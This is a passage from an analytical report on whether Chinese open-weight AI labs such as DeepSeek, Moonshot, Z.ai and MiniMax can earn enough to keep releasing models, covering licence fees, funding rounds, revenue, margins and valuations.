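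T-Head also gives Alibaba some protection from American export controls. Wu said that having more of its own chips in 2027 and 2028 would make the pace of model development "more controllable", according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). His warning about slower cloud growth suggests that T-Head cannot yet replace all the foreign chips Alibaba might lose.

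Besides the cycle of adoption and improvement, Luong's *Two Loops* describes an industrial loop in which factories and robot makers adopt cheap models, their machines produce data, and that data helps to build better models and products. China as a whole could gain a lot from this even if its labs made no money. But the manufacturer would usually own the data, so a lab would need an agreement to use it. The labs may also miss out on government money, since Rhodium expects state investment to remain focused on chips.

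### Can a lab charge the hosts?

Licence fees would give labs a direct share of the hosts' income, but LeadLeo Research Institute finds these fees are not yet a major source of revenue for Chinese labs with open-weight models. Labs earn better margins when they install models on the computers of banks, hospitals and government offices that don't want their data to leave the building. LeadLeo thinks this opportunity is shrinking, however.

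Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 is the most ambitious attempt to collect fees from companies that host open-weight models. Hosts with revenue above $20 million need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and Reuters reported that Moonshot was seeking up to 30 percent of what they earn from K3.

The licence fee would be a lot of money for a lab with too few chips. If a host spent 50 cents on computing for every dollar of K3 sales, it would pay Moonshot up to 30 cents and keep at least 20. Moonshot would make 50 cents if it served the same customer itself at the same cost, but it would need the computers to do so, whereas it could collect the fee without them.

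Moonshot's total income could also rise substantially. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek directly receives 8 percent of what customers spend on its models. If Moonshot received the same share for K3 and collected 30 percent of the rest, it would get about $36 of every $100 spent instead of $8. The actual amount would be lower, because small hosts and companies that run K3 for their own use would pay nothing.

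Moonshot reportedly asked hosts for 30 percent, but they may have agreed to much less. One earlier deal is public, though Moonshot did not disclose the price. The company said in March 2026 that Cursor was using its K2.5 model through the American host Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

If a large host refused to pay, Moonshot might struggle to force it. Its strongest claim would be copyright, which applies even to people who never agreed to a licence. But American copyright law protects only works with a human author, and training software sets the individual numbers in a model automatically. Moonshot could argue that its engineers' decisions about data and design make the model their work, but courts have not settled the question.

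Without copyright, Moonshot would have to rely on contract law. A host that accepted the terms when it downloaded K3 probably has a contract with Moonshot. A host that got the weights from a copy posted elsewhere could say it never agreed to them. Moonshot would also need to know how much each host earns from K3, which is hard to work out when a customer pays one subscription for dozens of models.

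Large cloud companies may pay anyway, because they dislike legal risk and want early access to the next Kimi model. MongoDB's experience is mildly encouraging. In 2018 it changed its licence to require cloud companies that sold its database as a service to either publish their own code or buy a commercial licence. Amazon responded with a compatible product that did not use MongoDB's code, but MongoDB's own hosted service kept growing and now brings in most of its revenue.

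Moonshot's customers can switch more easily than MongoDB's, who would have to move their data and often rewrite their software. A host that doesn't want to pay for K3 can offer DeepSeek's models under the MIT licence without paying a fee. Moonshot can therefore charge only what customers will pay extra for K3 over the best free alternative, and that amount may shrink each time another lab publishes a better model.

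## Can labs that live by selling models afford to keep releasing them?

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax have no online shops or large cloud business to cover their losses, so they have to pay for new models with sales or outside funding. In April 2026, ChinaTalk argued that the need for money was already pushing Chinese labs towards closed models.

### Did the need for money close the models?

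Alibaba had just launched Qwen3.6-Plus on its own cloud without publishing the weights, and Z.ai was keeping GLM-5-Turbo closed. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* blamed these decisions on a shortage of funds. Masayoshi Son, the Japanese investor who backed Alibaba early, had put nearly $100 billion into OpenAI and nothing into Chinese AI. Gulf investors had put about $15 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic, but about $100 million into Z.ai and MiniMax. ChinaTalk expected labs to keep publishing smaller models to attract foreign customers, but didn't think these could pay for the largest data centres. It also thought Beijing was very unlikely to spend billions on keeping the best models open, because officials preferred to fund chips.

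Chinese AI start-ups raised about $16 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised about $172 billion, though the two figures come from datasets compiled using different methods.

The labs kept publishing large models anyway. DeepSeek released V4 that same month, and The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* calls it the largest open-weight model up to then. In July Moonshot set a date for releasing Kimi K3's weights, and Alibaba promised to release the weights of Qwen3.8 Max. Z.ai published GLM-5.3-Flash in August. ChinaTalk was more accurate about the pressure to earn money, since Moonshot wants large hosts to pay for K3. So far the better forecast looks like that of a reader who commented on the article. The reader predicted a mix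 of open and closed models that would take years to develop, with China perhaps still publishing far more than the United States.

These releases don't prove that publishing models is profitable, because the labs may also have had political reasons for them. In ChinaTalk's July podcast *Kimi and Xi*, staff writer Aqib Zakaria said he suspected that Xi Jinping's speech in favour of openness was a warning to companies that wanted to close their models. Such a warning costs Beijing nothing, so ChinaTalk could have been right that the state wouldn't pay and still wrong about what the labs would do.

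Jordan Schneider was still sceptical after K3, saying on the same podcast that "you can't make money off of" an open-sourced model. He cares less about how good a model is than about how many chips a company has to run it on. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are worth so much partly because they can serve their models to huge numbers of paying customers. By ChinaTalk's count, the rest of the world has 10 to 12 times as much AI computing power as China. A lab like Moonshot could therefore keep up with the leaders' research and still earn very little from it.

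The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, asked Schneider that month how the labs were surviving. "No one has a good answer yet," he replied in CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*. He said they currently live on money from Chinese investors and large companies that believe in the dream. Later they might earn more in China's protected home market, or the state might keep funding them. He also recalled that Sam Altman once had no idea how OpenAI would make money. Schneider thinks a lab can get far without a business model if investors believe in it, so he isn't predicting that these labs will fail.

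### Does sharing research keep costs down?

Nathan Lambert thinks the labs can keep going for longer than outsiders expect because they learn from each other. In *How open model ecosystems compound* (2026), he estimates that about 80 percent of the computing behind a leading model goes to research and development, and the rest to the final training run. He takes the figure from the Allen Institute's records for Olmo 3 and an Epoch AI study of several labs, and warns that it is uncertain. Chinese labs publish very thorough technical reports, so each can skip some experiments that another has already run.

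The saving could be large. Suppose a lab spends $80 million on computing for research and $20 million on computing for the final training run. If other labs' reports let it skip a quarter of the research, it saves $20 million, as much as the final run costs.

But it isn't clear how much of one lab's research another can use. Lambert visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026. In an interview with Grace Shao, *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China’s AI Labs*, he said the labs test DeepSeek's ideas but sometimes find that those ideas don't improve their own models, because each lab has different chips and data. For the same reason, no common base model has emerged. One lab's main training run had lasted so long that he wasn't sure the company would have survived a failure.

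Lambert also accepts that, unlike users of open-source software, people who use an open-weight model don't improve the original, so the developer bears nearly all the cost. Labs also tend to keep their best versions of shared tools private. He thinks a consortium, in which several companies pay for one model, may become the only affordable way to keep open models near the frontier. He told Shao that even this could fail, because the members would ask too much of a single model.

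Shared research may explain how Chinese labs build good models on small budgets, but it gives no single lab much reason to give its own model away. A lab can read its rivals' reports whether or not it publishes anything itself, so the savings are a reason to want other labs to be open. It can also publish its findings and keep its weights private.

Lambert thinks Chinese labs release their models for commercial reasons. He says they struggle to sign contracts with large American companies, and publishing a model is their only practical way to influence that market. They also don't feel they lose much by publishing. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models closed because they earn more that way. If he is right, a Chinese lab should have less reason to publish as its own sales grow.

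### What happened to the lab with no business model?

In January 2026, Kevin Xu argued in Interconnected that DeepSeek's one lasting advantage was having "no business model". Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for research out of his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which made more than $700 million in profit in 2025. Researchers didn't have to compete with product teams for chips, and they had no soaring share options to make them jealous of each other. Xu also doubted that good research always needs more computing power. He wrote that he would have loved a stake as an investor, but that letting outsiders in would ruin "what made DeepSeek DeepSeek" for good.

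Within months, Liang let in outside investors for the first time. DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation of more than 350 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). The details came out because a listed luggage maker had to disclose that it had bought a small indirect stake.

The Decoder reports that outside investors put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. Only the state's AI investment fund invested directly and kept its voting rights. Liang supplied about 20 billion yuan, or 40 percent of the round. He told investors that he would put basic research ahead of short-term profit and keep releasing open models. Irene Zhang, another ChinaTalk writer, doubts that he has accepted the role of national champion, since he could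 have taken far more state money than he did.

By August, DeepSeek was planning a second funding round and about a gigawatt of extra computing capacity, roughly the output of a large power station, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $7.4 Billion Funding Round at $74 Billion Valuation* (2026). It had also decided to raise its API prices, which it was still cutting when Xu wrote in January. The round eventually raised $15 billion, nearly double the original target, and DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai in early 2027, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). It is also about to appoint its first chief financial officer.

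The two rounds total $22.4 billion, about 32 times High-Flyer's profit in 2025. The hedge fund could not have paid for expansion on that scale. But Xu's warning was about research culture, and it is too early to judge that. Liang's terms protect him from impatient investors for now, but a listing would weaken that protection. Shareholders could sell on any trading day, and researchers could watch their options rise and fall in value.

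### What do the accounts show?

Z.ai and MiniMax are listed companies, so their accounts are public. Beijing Business Today's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, Z.ai's revenue rose 400 percent from a year earlier to 954 million yuan, and MiniMax's rose 283 percent to $117 million. Over the same period, Z.ai's adjusted loss, which excludes items the company considers unrelated to its normal business, grew 12 percent to 1.96 billion yuan, and MiniMax's more than doubled to $293 million.

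Both companies now lose less per unit of revenue. Z.ai lost about 9.2 yuan per yuan of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 2.1 yuan a year later. MiniMax's loss fell from about $4.60 to $2.50 per dollar of revenue. But Z.ai is improving much faster. Its costs grew by about 1.3 yuan for every extra yuan of revenue, while MiniMax's grew by about $2.80 for every extra dollar.

The companies' sources of revenue have also changed. In the first half of 2026, Z.ai earned 87 percent of its revenue from its API and related cloud services. A year earlier, it had earned 85 percent by installing models on customers' own computers. At MiniMax, the share from its API platform and other business services rose from 30 to 63 percent. Li Di, who led the development of Microsoft's Xiaoice chatbot, told Beijing Business Today that this was a return to the cloud computing business model, in which every answer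 costs the seller money. The shift also makes both companies more dependent on the sales that third-party hosts can most easily take from them.

Those sales have grown extremely fast so far. Z.ai's API revenue reached an annualised $1.6 billion in August, according to Huxiu's *从40亿到130亿美元，中国大模型这波增长，可能和你想得不一样* (2026). That is about $130 million for the month, more than the API had earned in the whole first half of the year. In July Schneider had called the labs' 2025 revenue of around $150 million "truly pathetic".

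Z.ai's average API price doubled during the year, while the number of tokens it sold rose more than fortyfold. In July, Li (2026) wrote in *Z.ai widens lead over MiniMax* that investors had begun to ask which labs had this kind of pricing power. The price rises suggest that Chinese models are not yet a commodity, although the chip shortage probably helped Z.ai charge more.

Z.ai keeps little of this money. Huxiu reports that Z.ai's gross margin on API sales is 24.6 percent, compared with 82.9 percent for DeepSeek. If Z.ai kept that margin on $1.6 billion of annual sales, it would have about 2.6 billion yuan left after serving customers. That would cover about 60 percent of its other costs, which ran at an annual rate of roughly 4.4 billion yuan in the first half. It would need a margin of about 41 percent to break even. These estimates assume that research spending stays the same, which is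 unlikely while rivals train larger models.

MiniMax is further from covering its research spending. For every $100 of sales in the first half, it had about $18 left before research and development, on which it spent about $250, according to Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026). It would need about 14 times the revenue to cover the same research at the same margin. By August, sales were running at more than $800 million a year, about three and a half times the first-half rate. MiniMax is still publishing its models, and in October it released the weights of M3.1 Flash, a 428-billion-parameter model, TechNode reported.

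DeepSeek's API margin is the best evidence that a lab can give away its models and still sell access profitably. DeepSeek releases its models under the MIT licence, so any host can undercut its prices, yet it still appears to keep most of what its API customers pay. Rhodium Group estimates a much lower margin of 45 percent for the whole company. The cost of running DeepSeek's free chatbot probably explains much of the difference. If all its revenue came from the API, DeepSeek would spend about $17 of every $100 in revenue on serving paying customers and $38 on everyone else.

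### How long will investors pay?

Seven Chinese companies together still earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Rhodium Group, which put the seven companies' annualised revenue at $10.7 billion between March and August. ByteDance, which keeps its best models closed, accounted for $4 billion of this and Alibaba for $2.4 billion. The table gives Rhodium's estimates for the four specialist labs and their American rivals, as reported in Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026) and by China Money Network.

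| Company | Annualised revenue | Gross margin | Valuation as a multiple of annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | $1.6 billion | 26% | 46 |
| Moonshot | $1 billion | not given | 50 |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | 18% | not given |
| DeepSeek | $0.5 billion | 45% | 163 |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | not given | 34 |
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 65% | 21 |

Investors pay far more per dollar of revenue for Chinese labs than for American ones, so they must expect very fast growth. DeepSeek's ratio of valuation to revenue depends heavily on whose revenue estimate is right. TMTPost's *ARR真的是大模型企业的黄金指标吗？* puts its revenue at about $1 billion a year and the ratio at 74. Even on those figures, DeepSeek would need about three and a half times as much revenue at the same valuation to match Anthropic's ratio.

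Rhodium Group concludes that the expansion of Chinese AI companies probably depends on stock market conditions. Those conditions were very good for the labs in 2026. Bianews reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and similar companies raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026. ChinaTalk's April article did not predict this. American labs still raise much more, but Chinese labs no longer seem so short of money that they must close their models.

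The state has also contributed more than ChinaTalk expected. State funds and related institutions supplied about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026, according to Bianews, though their share was much higher in chips and servers. By August, in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, ChinaTalk was comparing AI with solar panels and electric cars, industries that China built up with state capital. It thought the outcome would depend on how officials used the money.

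Labs' share prices can turn quickly, sometimes because a rival releases a free model. When Schneider discussed Moonshot's new model, K3, in July, Z.ai's shares had fallen 45 percent in a month, and he attributed at least some of the fall to K3. In the autumn sell-off, MiniMax was down more than 15 percent and Z.ai more than 11 percent on the morning of 16 November, according to Yicai's *港股大模型概念股走低* (2026). On 2 December Z.ai rose more than 4 percent and then dropped to more than 10 percent below its previous close, according to Eastmoney's *港股大模型股冲高回落 智谱跌超10%* (2026). These are movements within a single day, so they don't show the total fall over the autumn.

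A lower share price doesn't reduce the money a company has already raised. Z.ai has raised more than 30 billion yuan from its listing and later share sales, Huxiu reports. That would cover losses at the first-half rate for more than seven years, although Z.ai presumably raised it to spend faster. But if a lab's shares are cheap when it next needs money, it has to sell a larger part of the company to pay for the same training run, and keeping its next model closed may look like the easier way to raise cash.
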